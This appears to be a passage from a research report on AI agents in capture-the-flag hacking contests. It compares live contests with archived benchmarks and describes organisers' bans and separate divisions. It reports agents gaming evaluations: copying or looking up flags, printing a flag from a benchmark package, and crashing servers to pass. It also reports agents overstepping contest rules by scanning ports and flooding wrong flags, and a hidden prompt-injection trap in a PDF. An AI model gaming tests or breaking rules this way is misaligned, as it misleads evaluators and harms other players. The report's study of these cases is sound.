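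Reporting only the best of several results can have a large effect, even for a mediocre entrant. If an average team were equally likely to finish anywhere in the field, its best result from seven contests would, on average, be 12.5% of the way down the rankings. Real ranks are less random, since a good team usually does well, but a team's best result will still tend to overstate its ability.

Anthropic argues that a live contest forces "an honest snapshot" of a model, because there isn't time to improve the model before the contest ends. This is an advantage over a private test, which a company can repeat until it likes the result. The advantage holds only if the company, before it knows its score, commits to publishing it. It could do this simply by announcing its entry before the contest starts.

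Companies that never enter, like the nine startups that Palisade invited in vain, may bias the record in the other direction.

### What a report of a live entry should state

Readers could correct for most of these influences themselves if every report included seven things:

- **Model:** the exact version of each model used.
- **Harness:** the tools and prompts, and how many copies ran at once.
- **Human actions:** each hint, restart and manual submission, listed by challenge.
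- **Cost:** the total spent on the run, including failed attempts.
- **Hours run:** when the agent started and stopped, and why it stopped.
- **Active teams:** how many teams solved at least one challenge, with AI teams counted separately.
- **Final rank:** the place at the end of the contest, with the number of solves and the number of tied teams.

The table scores two reports against this list: Anthropic's on Claude's seven contests, and the one by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on CAI at Dragos. A full answer earns one point and a partial answer half a point.

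| Item | Claude, seven contests | CAI at Dragos |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No, only "Claude" (0) | Partly: alias1, plus unnamed other models (½) |
| Harness | Partly: some tools, no number of copies (½) | Mostly: open-source framework, named agent and settings, no number of copies (½) |
| Human actions | Partly: described, but not by challenge (½) | Partly: types of help, but no count (½) |
| Cost | No (0) | No (0) |
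| Hours run | Partly: one late start and a chart for picoCTF (½) | Yes: 24 of 48 hours, with reasons (1) |
| Active teams | Partly: clearly given only for picoCTF (½) | No, only "1,000+ teams" (0) |
| Final rank | Yes, including the two zeros (1) | Yes, alongside the peak (1) |
| Total | 3 of 7 | 3½ of 7 |

The totals are rough, and the half points are a matter of judgement. But neither report gives the cost, which is especially striking because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticise Anthropic and Google DeepMind for leaving it out of their benchmark results. Their retrospective estimates that a billion tokens would cost $119 with their mix of models and $5,940 with Claude Opus 4.5 alone. Those figures are projections from list prices, so they don't show what CAI spent in any of its five contests. Tang and colleagues gave costs for all twelve of their configurations, so the number isn't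 hard to provide.

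## What a live contest shows that a benchmark of old challenges cannot

An archived benchmark avoids many of the problems with live ranks, because the researcher decides how many copies of the agent run, for how long, and how often they retry. Anthropic and Palisade still argue for live contests, on four main grounds:

- The challenges are new, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.
- People attempt the same challenges in the same period.
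- Many independent teams get more out of a model than a single evaluator does.
- A contest is too short for a developer to tune a model on its challenges.

### Old challenges, public answers

In 2025, Lee and colleagues tested the same agents on old and new challenges. They ran two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with each of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and allowed three attempts per challenge, at up to about $3 each. The agents solved 14.4% of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of the challenges in five live contests. All six combinations did better on the old challenges.

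The old challenges may simply have been easier. Lee and colleagues found that CTFtime gives the two sets of contests broadly similar weights, but those weights often come from a vote by the teams, so they are a rough guide to difficulty. The researchers also reran D-CIPHER on the benchmark with an extra instruction not to use any pre-trained knowledge about the challenge:

| Model | Old challenges | Old challenges, with the instruction | Live challenges |
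|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 10.0% | 5.7% |

The instruction closed about half of the gap between old and live challenges for GPT-4.1 and two-fifths of it for Gemini. This suggests that memory inflates benchmark scores, but it doesn't measure by how much. A prompt can't make a model forget a solution, and the instruction may also have made the models less likely to use ordinary security knowledge.

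*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes an extreme form of memorisation that EnIGMA's developers called soliloquizing. The model writes its commands and their supposed output in a single response, without interacting with the target, and sometimes ends with a flag it memorised in training.

Newer models seem to recall flags outright only rarely. Milner and colleagues examined 1,056 runs in which recent models found the flag on archived benchmarks, and judged that the model had recalled it from training in nine. Memory probably helps more often than that, because a model that remembers where a program's weakness is must still exploit it, and its log would look as if it had found the weakness itself.

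Looking up the answer is a bigger problem. When Lee and colleagues gave the agent D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 cheating attempts in the logs, 63 of which involved copying a flag. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and printed the flag from it.

Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old Cybench logs and found four such solves, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Hamin and Edelman, who work there, put the rate at 0.3% of logs and call it a lower bound. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges and found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 successful runs, or 37%. Their models were mostly newer, had dedicated search tools, and were not told to avoid looking up solutions.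 The rates also have different denominators, because CAISI's includes failed runs.

The 37% doesn't mean that the models were unable to solve those challenges legitimately. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only eight of them cleanly, but after a short instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. Its original score of 19 was therefore a better guide to its ability than the eight clean solves. The 21 models with valid results under both conditions had 205 passes without the instruction, 130 of them clean, and 174 clean passes with it. Compared with the 174, the original total was inflated by about 18%, much less than the 58% found by comparing it with the 130.

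Probably the best reason to enter a live contest is that it avoids most of this trouble, since nobody has published solutions to its challenges when it starts.

### What newness leaves open

A new challenge can still call for a standard technique that the model learned in training. Solving a new challenge shows that an agent can apply published knowledge to a case that nobody has written up. This is useful to an attacker, but it isn't evidence that the agent can discover new kinds of weakness.

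Solutions can also leak while a contest is running. Anthropic writes that it can be sure Claude didn't see the answers in its training data, which is reasonable, but an agent with web access could still find a flag that a player posted an hour earlier. The risk is small in a contest of 24 or 48 hours and larger in one like Pointer Overflow, which lasted 64 days. Outsiders can check for this only if entrants publish their agents' logs.

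Some live contests, such as CSAW's for language models, reuse old challenges. Even new challenges don't stay new, because players publish write-ups as soon as the contest ends. *Capture the Flags* (2026) describes Evolve-CTF, software that gets more use out of old challenges by rewriting their source code into more complex variants with the same weakness. The researchers selected 21 challenges that strong models could already solve, dropped some for technical reasons, and tested 13 model configurations on variants of the rest. A model that solves the variants probably isn't relying on the exact text of the original, but it may still remember the method, so variants only partly replace new challenges.

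### People on the same clock

Archived benchmarks often have poor data on human performance. Cybench, for example, records how long the first team took to solve each challenge. In the discussion under *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) agrees with a reader that this is the fastest time of some group, not the time a typical expert would take.

Using first-solve times to measure difficulty can change the results a lot. Peters anchored his other estimates of CTF difficulty mainly to these times and found a 50% time horizon of only six minutes for the best models in June 2025. Palisade estimated about an hour from a live contest in March 2025 with thousands of human teams. The tasks and agents also differed, and *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) mentions that the earlier work gave each model a single attempt. But Peters thinks the first-solve times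 may be a significant reason why his horizons were so much lower than METR's for software tasks.

A live contest gives the evaluator solve times from many people, including slow ones, at almost no cost. This advantage has shrunk because many of the leading human teams were using agents by 2026. A new public contest now shows how long a challenge takes people without AI only if its organisers can enforce a ban on AI.

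Researchers can instead recruit people for a controlled study. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned to measure how much AI helps people below expert level. The trial had 157 participants, far fewer than a large contest. But random assignment makes the people with and without AI comparable, unlike the teams on a public scoreboard.

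### More teams, better agents

A low score may mean only that the evaluator used the model badly. Petrov and Volkov give two earlier examples. In 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflow tests and 24% on advanced memory corruption tests. Google's Project Naptime then raised these to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. Palisade raised the reported success rate on InterCode-CTF from 40% to 92% with five weeks of work.

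Petrov and Volkov attribute both InterCode figures to GPT-4o. But the 40% comes from a 2023 paper that predates GPT-4o, and Milner and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the newer model.

In both examples, one team also improved on another team's result. This shows that a second attempt can help a great deal, but not that a crowd is necessary. The 2025 contests provide more direct evidence, which is mixed. At Cyber Apocalypse, the outside entrant CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's best agent solved five, so a test of Palisade's agents alone would have badly underestimated what AI could do. At the easier AI vs. Humans contest, Palisade's Claude Code entry solved as many challenges as the best outside agent.

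Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for the teams that get the best performance out of AI on a given set of tasks. They suggest that government agencies fund AI tracks at existing contests, since hundreds take place every year. Their own prize pool was only $7,500.

That figure makes elicitation look cheaper than it is. CAI's developers won $750 after spending about 500 hours on their harness, which would cost $25,000 at $50 an hour. They must have had reasons to build it besides the prize money, such as their business. Small prizes can attract people who already have an agent, but they probably won't persuade anyone to build a good one from scratch.

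An evaluator could also offer the same bounty without a live contest, by awarding it to the best agent on a set of secret tasks and running the submitted agents itself.

### A short window

Developers can work on a public benchmark for months, changing the prompts and tools after each failure. The final score then partly reflects how well they have adapted the agent to those tasks. Anthropic points out that a contest of a few days is too short for developers to update the model itself.

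Entrants can, however, change the prompts and tools in their harness during a contest, as 0ca did at NeuroGrid. Teams can also tune their agents on earlier contests by the same organisers. Human teams prepare in the same way, so this isn't unfair, but a live result can still depend on familiarity with one organiser's style.

The short window also leaves no chance to redo a run after a mistake, such as Claude's late start at AI vs. Humans or Palisade's unsuitable harness at Cyber Apocalypse. On a benchmark, the researchers would have fixed the problem and run the test again. In a contest, the mistake affects the final score, so the score accurately records what happened but is sometimes a poor measure of the model.

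### How much 19 out of 20 proves

An agent's result in a live contest usually comes from a single run on a small number of challenges. Four agents solved 19 of 20 at AI vs. Humans. If the challenges are treated as a random sample from a large collection of similar ones, the Wilson method gives a range for the agent's success rate on the whole collection:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

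Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of challenges, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, the interval is 0.877 ± 0.114, or roughly 76% to 99%. This score could plausibly have come from an agent that fails nearly a quarter of such challenges or from one that almost never fails.

The same method gives 48% to 85% for React&Plan, which solved 14. The two ranges overlap, but the agents faced the same challenges, so it is better to compare them challenge by challenge. No agent solved the last challenge, so React&Plan's 14 solves were all among the 19 that Palisade's Claude Code solved. The two agents therefore differed on five challenges, all of which Claude Code solved. If they had been equally good, the chance of all five differences favoring the same agent would be one in 16. Claude Code was probably better, but even a gap of five solves isn't conclusive.

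These calculations depend on the 20 challenges being representative, but they weren't, because Palisade chose two categories that suited AI. The interval doesn't include the resulting error, and no formula can correct for it.

Repeated runs on a benchmark would reduce some of the uncertainty. If an agent solves a challenge in three runs out of ten, researchers know that a single success was partly luck. But even 100 runs on the same 20 challenges would give them little evidence of how the agent would do on a 21st, so a good estimate needs more challenges as well as more runs. In their live contests, Lee and colleagues didn't have time to run each combination often enough to calculate reliable intervals.

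### Fixed tasks, budgets and traces

A benchmark also lets researchers test models from different years on the same tasks, which live contests can't do because their challenges change each time. But fixed tasks stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. Kouremetis and colleagues note that Anthropic called Cybench "saturated" when Claude Opus 4.6 came close to a perfect score.

Budgets are also easier to control in a benchmark. Milner and colleagues limited every attempt to $3, whereas entrants in live contests rarely disclose what they spent. A low limit makes the comparison between models fairer, though it can understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

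Full logs, or traces, may be the biggest advantage. When Milner and colleagues counted a solve only if the trace contained evidence of an actual attack, every model's score fell by 17.4–22.6%, and the models' ranking changed. Not all of the excluded solves were cheating, because some challenges are flawed and leave the flag where an agent can read it without an attack.

There doesn't seem to be a quick substitute for reading the trace. The researchers tried to identify suspicious solves from the command that first produced the flag, but the test flagged 28.2% of the genuine attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported solves, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and a shortcut in another.

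Live contests could also collect traces. Xi and colleagues required them at CSAW. In 2025 they offered up to 25% bonus credit for autonomous or customised agents with detailed traces, even if the agents solved nothing.

### Unreleased tasks with measured human times

An evaluator can combine many of these advantages by writing new tasks, keeping them secret, and timing skilled people on them. Tang and colleagues did something close to this on a small scale. Both students and agents attempted their 17 unreleased challenges, and they recorded what each agent cost.

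Larger efforts so far tend to provide some of what a live contest does. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its own suite of narrow cyber tasks. Estimating takes less work than measuring but is easier to get wrong. AISI also warns that these times only roughly predict how hard a task is for AI, which struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes some that people find hard.

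Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, tested ten security professionals. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, each with a budget of two million tokens, succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts roughly three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Peters' six minutes, doubling every five months as he estimated, would have reached less than 20 minutes by February 2026, when these models came out. This gap suggests that the choice of tasks and human times can matter as much as several generations of models. With only ten professionals, a few unusually fast or slow people could also shift the result.

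Keeping a benchmark's tasks private prevents models from looking up the answers, but they can still exploit weaknesses in the scoring. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench, a test in which agents exploit known software flaws, and added some private tasks to it. In 4.8% of the logs, models passed by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

Outsiders also have to trust the evaluator, since they can't inspect the tasks. Unreleased tasks with measured human times are still better for tracking progress from one model to the next, because evaluators can repeat them under fixed conditions. A live contest is most useful as a check on those results, because its organisers choose the challenges, the opponents are strangers, and a developer can't quietly replace a test that goes badly.

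### Attacks on defended networks

Neither method shows whether an agent could break into a real network while people are defending it. In a Jeopardy contest, the player knows that a weakness exists and that finding it will produce a flag. Nobody is watching for intruders, and there is usually no penalty for submitting a wrong flag. An attacker on a real network may spend hours on machines with no useful weakness, and one careless scan can alert the defenders.

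*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions by testing ten professionals and seven agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. Of its reports, 82% were valid, which implies that two out of 11 were false.

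The study is better evidence about real networks than a CTF score, but it compared penetration testers, whose job is to find and report weaknesses. A count of valid vulnerabilities doesn't measure whether an agent could stay hidden, keep its access after the defenders responded, or do serious damage.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of offence alone, such as CTFs, leave out defenders' ability to use AI. The collegiate defence contests had live opponents on both sides, and by 2026 both sides were using Claude. But Anthropic's own entry defended, so its rank doesn't measure how well Claude attacks.

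## Bans, separate divisions and contests for agents

By spring 2026, a public scoreboard could show what people achieve without AI only if the organisers kept AI off it. Some organisers banned AI, some gave players who avoid agents a separate scoreboard, and others set up agent-only contests. Checking that an agent works without human help proved much easier than checking that people work without AI.

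Bans on agents are hard to enforce partly because a CTF challenge has only one output, the flag, as the Mastodon user lina points out. The flag is the same string whether a person or an agent found it. Some programming contests also ban language models, but their organisers can examine each submitted program for signs that a model wrote it.

### Two total bans

LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, bans all generative AI except machine translation. The organisers' main reasons are that beginners lose motivation to learn when their peers can solve a challenge with ChatGPT, and that challenge writers lose motivation when they expect a machine to solve their work. The organisers considered milder rules, such as allowing only free models or banning only agents, but decided that a total ban was easier to understand and that free models might soon be able to solve the challenges too.

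The organisers write that they "won't" enforce the ban. They rely on trust, as they always have for the rules against sharing flags and getting outside help. Honest players therefore give up a useful tool that dishonest players can keep using. Teams that dislike the ban can play elsewhere, and the organisers accept that the community may split.

The players in the 2026 final seem to have liked the ban. EPFL (2026) quotes members of three of the ten teams, who all said that playing without AI was more fun. But they had chosen to enter a contest with this rule, and the article comes from the university that hosted it. EPFL also describes LakeCTF as the first major open CTF with a full ban. That depends on what counts as "major", since Brigham Young University's BYUCTF also had a full ban in 2026.

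The winner of the LakeCTF final scored 1,843 points, the second team 1,829 and the tenth 657, whereas the top 50 teams at picoCTF 2026 all tied. The ban may have helped separate the teams, but LakeCTF was also a much harder contest and, according to Debono, used a steeper scoring curve.

BYUCTF enforced its ban. In camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), one of the organisers recalls expecting to ban five to seven of the top 25 teams. The organisers had to remove 65 teams before they had ten that they considered clean, and published the scoreboard days late.

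Not all of the 65 banned teams had used AI. The organisers also banned teams for sharing flags and using several accounts, and they often found AI use hard to prove. In most cases they banned a whole team for one member's actions. The number of bans indicates how much work it takes to enforce rules in an open online contest, but it doesn't measure how common AI use was.

### More than a hundred bans at RITSEC

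Under the written rules of the RITSEC CTF in April 2026, using AI to solve challenges autonomously was against the spirit of the competition. The organisers meant to ban more than that. According to the contest's challenge lead, players could ask a model to explain a type of attack but couldn't give it any challenge files. A player could reasonably have thought that discussing a file with a chatbot was allowed, and several voters on CTFtime complained that the rules were vague.

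The organisers' best evidence against a team was that it had submitted invented flags. They disqualified such teams first and heard appeals afterwards. When a team looked suspicious for other reasons, they asked it to explain its solutions. This took a lot of work, so they checked only the top 50 or so teams and the leading student teams.

The lead estimates that about 800 teams competed and that the organisers disqualified just over 100. CTFtime lists 663 teams, which is consistent with that estimate if the final results leave out the banned teams. Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's world ranking, 36 entered, and the organisers disqualified 28 of those 36 (78%), compared with roughly 13% of the whole field.

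Part of this difference exists because the organisers checked the top of the scoreboard most closely, and the lead is confident that more checking would have led to many more bans. Still, if the organisers were right in most of these cases, using AI had become normal among the strongest teams even though the contest prohibited it.

About 20 teams appealed, and the organisers reversed one ban, that of WombatWarfare, which finished fourth. One in 20 isn't a reliable estimate of the share of bans that were wrong, because the organisers judged the appeals themselves and some wrongly banned teams may not have appealed. The appeals also showed that some players had hidden their AI use from their teammates and that others had never read the rules.

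Players were sharply divided. In CTFtime's vote on the contest's rating weight, most people gave it either one point or 72, which is close to the maximum. Supporters praised the organisers for removing "sloppers", slang for players who let AI do the work. Critics wrote that the organisers had banned half the scoreboard "for being too good". The vote is a poor measure of opinion, though, because some people voted low only to cancel out the organisers' votes, and one voter noted that banned teams couldn't vote.

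Two of the disqualified teams seem to have come from AI companies. The challenge lead believes Anthropic's staff ran one of them. The other identified itself as a team from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, when it asked the organisers to lift its ban. The lead objected to companies submitting flags and competing against people when the rules forbade it, but not to their testing models on the challenges privately. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat.

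Bans make live entries harder to use as a research method. A company that wants a real rank has to submit flags, which it can't do under a ban without the organisers' permission. The organisers could give it a hidden account, so that they can confirm the score without ranking the agent among the human teams.

### Disqualified agents at picoCTF

In March 2026, picoCTF's organisers disqualified some entrants for what their agents had done. Kearns and colleagues report that agents in the logs scanned ports, testing which network services a machine offers. Agents also submitted large numbers of wrong flags, faster than a person could by hand. Later that month, Anthropic's agents also scanned the red team's servers during a defence contest.

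Some of the wrong flags came from websites that listed fake flags as real ones. Players told the organisers that their agents had found these sites, copied the flags and submitted them without checking. Some players protested that they hadn't meant to cheat. Others asked the organisers to get the websites taken down.

The protest isn't very convincing. An agent that submits a flag from such a website is copying an answer, and its owner chose to let it submit flags unsupervised. A player can also tell an agent not to copy answers, and a similar instruction worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in the tests by Kouremetis and colleagues.

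Rules against scanning and flooding are easier to enforce than a ban on AI, because the organisers can see violations in their own logs and don't have to prove what software a player used. But these rules protect the contest's systems more than its fairness, since an agent can follow them and still win.

Kearns and colleagues call their evidence about these agents preliminary. They doubt that organisers can sustain a ban on AI in large contests where nobody knows the players. They expect rules to work better in classrooms, clubs and local events, where people can see each other's work.

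### Separate scoreboards

UMassCTF 2026 offered the same challenges in two divisions rather than banning agents entirely. The Regular division allowed agents. The "Old Fashioned" division prohibited agents that solve a challenge without meaningful human involvement, but it encouraged players to use chatbots to ask questions, write scripts and fix errors. The Old Fashioned scoreboard therefore doesn't measure how well people do without AI.

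UMassCTF relied on an honour system and gave prizes only in the Regular division, so that nobody had a financial reason to cheat in the Old Fashioned division. The organisers rejected monitoring software as too invasive. Players in the Old Fashioned division could earn CTFtime points only by submitting the same flags in the Regular division, where they competed against agents.

KalmarCTF ran a simpler version in spring 2026. Teams could declare that they made little use of language models and appear on a separate scoreboard, which had no prizes. Every vote listed on CTFtime gave the contest 74 points, almost the maximum. Three commenters praised the separate scoreboard, but most of the others praised the challenges or the contest in general, so the votes are only weak evidence that an optional division annoys fewer people than a strict ban.

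Comparing two divisions that attempt the same challenges could also show how much agents help, but only roughly, because teams choose their division, as they did at NeuroGrid.

CTFtime's world ranking counts results from both RITSEC and UMassCTF's Regular division, which have opposite rules on agents. A team's yearly rating can therefore include points earned under either rule, which makes the ranking harder to interpret.

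### Filters, traps and declarations

*Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026) describes technical measures that organisers tried at several other contests. FCSC, which France's cybersecurity agency uses to build a national team, banned AI in April 2026 and looked for the labels that AI tools use to identify themselves to a server. Hack10 put its challenge server behind Cloudflare, a service that filters web traffic, and blocked traffic from AI tools.

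These filters take less work than interviewing teams, but they apply only when a player connects to the organisers' server. Apvrille (2026) points out in *CTFs and AI* that they don't help with challenges that players download and solve on their own computers. Many cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges work this way.

Apvrille also leads the organisation of Ph0wn, a contest with about 200 participants, and tried to build a trap for language models into one of its beginner challenges. The challenge came as a PDF with invisible instructions not to explain the data or write a program that solved the challenge, and to give a fake flag if the player insisted on an answer. In December 2025, Claude followed these instructions.

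The organisers dropped the trap because they doubted it would still work at the contest in March. Tests that spring supported their doubts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own still didn't reveal the real flag, but an agent found it in 20 minutes using the same model and in four minutes using Sonnet 4.6.

Ph0wn used a false lead in another challenge, and the organisers saw it being followed on a participant's laptop. Insomni'hack hid disruptive instructions in a file meant for coding agents, but misspelled the file's name.

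Apvrille lists RITSEC among the contests that used such traps, but RITSEC's challenge lead says the organisers decided against hidden instructions because these no longer stop a competent agent.

NorthSec took a more permissive approach in May 2026. It asked players to declare when they had found a flag with AI, either in their feedback on the challenge or by submitting the flag through a separate connection. This takes players almost no effort and could give researchers a record of how each team found each flag, which most scoreboards lack. But the organisers can't verify the declarations, and it is unclear what a player should declare when AI helped only a little.

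### What players say about AI

Ph0wn asked its participants for their views after the 2026 contest. Apvrille reports these answers:

| View | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Wants to win, with or without AI | 30% |
| Wants to learn from a few challenges, with or without AI | 30% |
| Sees AI as a new way of solving challenges and still likes CTFs | 20% |
| Finds that AI ruins the fun when it solves a challenge easily | About 10% |
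| Doesn't use AI | About 10% |

Apvrille concludes that 80% of players do not resent AI, and that challenge authors object to it more than players do. Players also wanted to learn about AI, and 70% of the requests for new kinds of challenges involved it.

The answers come from one contest's feedback form, so the 80% may not hold for players in general. They also don't show how many players would prefer a contest without AI. Someone who wants to win "with or without AI" might be happy with a ban that applied to everyone. UMassCTF's organisers describe teams that dislike agents but use them to avoid falling behind. So the survey doesn't contradict the enthusiasm at LakeCTF, and some players may hold both views.

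Apvrille also noticed that players say publicly they hardly use AI, although it is on nearly every screen at a contest. Apvrille attributes this more to self-deception than to lying, since people like to think they did the hard part themselves. Either is a bad sign for honour systems and declarations, which depend on players describing their AI use accurately.

### Contests for agents

Hack The Box lets the organisers who use its platform decide whether to allow AI. Its *MCP Server options for admins* lists three settings for the connection that agents can use to take part. By default, the connection is disabled and AI use isn't permitted. Organisers can also make AI optional or admit only participants who use the connection. Disabling the connection doesn't show whether players use AI on their own computers, so organisers also need a rule against AI and another way to enforce it.

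Petrov and Volkov proposed adding AI tracks to existing contests. Several organisers have since created contests or challenges for agents, often to teach students how to build them. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF* asks entrants to build an agent that works without human intervention, or improve one the organisers provide. ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) says the contest introduced its agentic challenges that year to reflect how the field is changing. Each student team needed a teacher or lecturer as an adviser to enter, and iCTF (2026) promised to vet the teams and advisers by hand, which would be hard to do for thousands of anonymous teams.

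The AI Village, which runs events at DEF CON, announced a contest called HalCTF for August 2026. According to AI Village's *HalCTF*, teams of up to five people upload an agent packaged as a container of at most 1.5 GB. The agent then attacks the targets and submits flags by itself within a set period. The organisers call the contest the first of its kind, although iCTF had run students' agents in its own environment five months earlier.

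All the agents in HalCTF send their requests to a central model service, so a team gains nothing from owning expensive hardware. Access to AI varies a lot at other contests. Fewer than 30% of the respondents at Ph0wn had a paid account, while nearly every team at the more competitive Insomni'hack seemed to have one. With a shared service, differences in the results should depend mostly on the harness. However, the results can't show what an agent would achieve with a stronger model or a bigger budget.

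People never interact with the targets directly in HalCTF, so autonomy is easy to check. But each run needs a new container, which suggests that a team can improve its agent after a failed run. If so, the final score also reflects what people learned between runs, even though each run is autonomous.

In *AgentCTF x AgentXploit*, a contest by the University of California research centre Berkeley RDI, entrants test their agents on published tasks and submit both the agents and their results. The organisers then rerun each agent to confirm its results and also score it on hidden tasks. The rerun can expose false results, and the hidden tasks can expose agents that work only on tasks their developers have seen.

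Organisers can't check a human team by rerunning it in a container, so the nearest substitute is to watch the team play. Debono doesn't think that banning AI will save CTFs, but points out that organisers have much more freedom to enforce a ban at on-site contests. On-site contests are also small, with 80 participants at LakeCTF's final compared with 14,286 at picoCTF 2026. To compare people and agents fairly, organisers could have people play on site without AI and run the agents themselves on the same new challenges.

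## New formats and scoring, and the dispute over open online contests

Bans and separate divisions control who uses AI but leave the contest unchanged. Some players and sponsors think the real problem is the open online Jeopardy contest. One player argues that it is already dead, while others think it still works at the top level. OtterSec, Debono's security firm, is paying for alternatives.

### The case that the open format is dead

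*The CTF scene is dead* came out on 1 May 2026. Its author played for TheHackersCrew, which regularly placed in the top ten of major contests until the end of 2025.

After GPT-4 came out, a player could paste a medium-difficulty cryptography challenge into ChatGPT and have the solution ten minutes later. ChatGPT still couldn't solve most hard challenges, so the contests still worked. The author thinks Claude Opus 4.5 changed this by solving almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. A team could start one copy of Claude for each challenge, wait an hour, and work only on what was left.

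The results of easy and medium contests support this premise. At BSidesSF in 2026, for example, 16 teams solved every challenge. The premise may also hold for some harder contests. One player, voting on CTFtime, estimated that AI could solve all but three challenges at a March 2026 contest, apparently the DiceCTF qualifier.

The next premise is that scores then depend on automation and on how many tokens a team can afford. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) offers some support, since agents' success on Cybench rose steadily with spending. The success rate could not have fallen, because a challenge solved for $2 also counts as solved at every higher budget, but it could have levelled off early. On a defensive test, by contrast, the strongest models came close to their best score within about 20 tool calls.

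In live contests, money seems to matter most near the top of the rankings, where a $100-a-month subscription wasn't enough to get a team at BSidesSF. Apvrille argues in *CTFs and AI* that few players pay to win. The teams Apvrille spoke to hadn't bought a subscription for the contest but had access through work, a friend or in-house servers. This still gives players with generous employers an advantage.

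The argument's third point is about beginners, who used to be able to see their improvement on the scoreboard and eventually join better teams. If automated teams take the top places, beginners either see no progress or start using AI before they have learned the skills it replaces. The picoCTF results partly fit this, because returning players have become less likely to improve their percentile, but they don't show that anyone lost motivation. The author also recommends practice sites to beginners, which suggests that they are losing a competition more than a way to learn.

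Some organisers plan to try contests without rankings, according to *CTFs and AI*. This would remove a reason to cheat, but players would also lose a way to measure their progress against others.

Finally, challenge writers have less reason to spend weeks on something that an agent solves in minutes. Debono, who writes challenges, adds that they no longer get feedback from players who have struggled with their work. At the March contest, a few voters complained that some challenges felt rushed or poorly tested. Writers losing interest could explain this, but contests also had rushed challenges before agents took part.

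The author also reports that TheHackersCrew and other well-known teams have stopped playing, play with far fewer people, or struggle to reach the top ten. The author is a good source on TheHackersCrew, but a count of active teams over several years, including new teams that replaced old ones, would be better evidence about the scene as a whole.

### Qualifiers, chess engines and the skill of directing agents

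In reply, Include Security points out that because of dynamic scoring, the challenges AI can't solve still decide the winner at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON.

The essay accepts that AI can't solve every challenge in these finals, but argues that very few people play in them and that they must first get through easier qualifiers. If agents can clear the qualifiers, fewer of the people who could solve the hardest challenges will ever reach them.

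BSidesSF shows how this could happen. If it had been the qualifier for a 12-team final, speed alone would have decided which of the 16 teams with perfect scores got in. DEF CON shows less sign of this, as Blue Water finished second in 2025 and won in 2026. But the 2026 qualifier penalised teams for solving challenges with AI alone, so its results don't show what happens when agents play freely.

Another reply is that directing agents is a skill. Ph0wn's feedback form asked how much AI had helped with each challenge. For Sploosh Kaboom 2, one team reported a fully automatic solution and three said AI hadn't helped at all. Apvrille takes such answers as evidence of skill, but the teams may also have used different models. The campus contest provides better evidence, because students with more experience using AI for security succeeded more than twice as often with the same assistant.

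The essay's author doubts that contests measure even this skill well, because much of the software for running agents is open source or easy to produce with AI. The winners of BSidesSF published theirs. If every team used it, the remaining differences would come largely from money and luck.

Some players compare language models to chess engines, which dominate human players but haven't ended competitive chess. The author replies that chess players aren't allowed to use an engine during a game. This is a fair correction, but it supports keeping AI out of contests more than giving up on the contests.

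### Steeper score curves

KalmarCTF and LakeCTF kept the Jeopardy format but, according to Debono, used a steeper score curve with a larger gap between the highest and lowest values. The aim is to let a single challenge solved by people win the contest when agents have solved all the others.

The rCTF manual charts a standard scoring curve and a steep one for a challenge that starts at 500 points and has a minimum of 100. After ten solves, the challenge is worth about 334 points on the standard curve and 260 on the steep one. After 50 solves, it is worth 162 and 144, respectively.

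Suppose only one team solves a hard challenge, making it worth 500 points, while 50 teams solve each of the common ones. The table shows how many common challenges the hard one outweighs. The last two rows assume the organisers lower the minimum to 10 points and keep the shape of the curve.

| Curve | Minimum | Value of a common challenge | Common solves outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 162 | 3 |
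| Steep | 100 | 144 | 3 |
| Standard | 10 | 86 | 5 |
| Steep | 10 | 64 | 7 |

In this example, the steeper curve makes no practical difference until the organisers also lower the minimum. One team's agents solve 27 common challenges, while another team solves 20 of them and the hard one. With the standard curve and a minimum of 100, the first team wins by 4,374 points to 3,740. With the steeper curve and a minimum of 10, the second team wins by 1,780 to 1,728.

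The change helps a team that solves something rare but misses some common challenges, such as a small team without many agents. It can't separate teams that have solved the same challenges, so no scoring curve would have broken the 16-way tie at BSidesSF. Debono also expects the method to stop working as models improve, because it needs at least one challenge that agents can't solve.

### On-site play and shared screens

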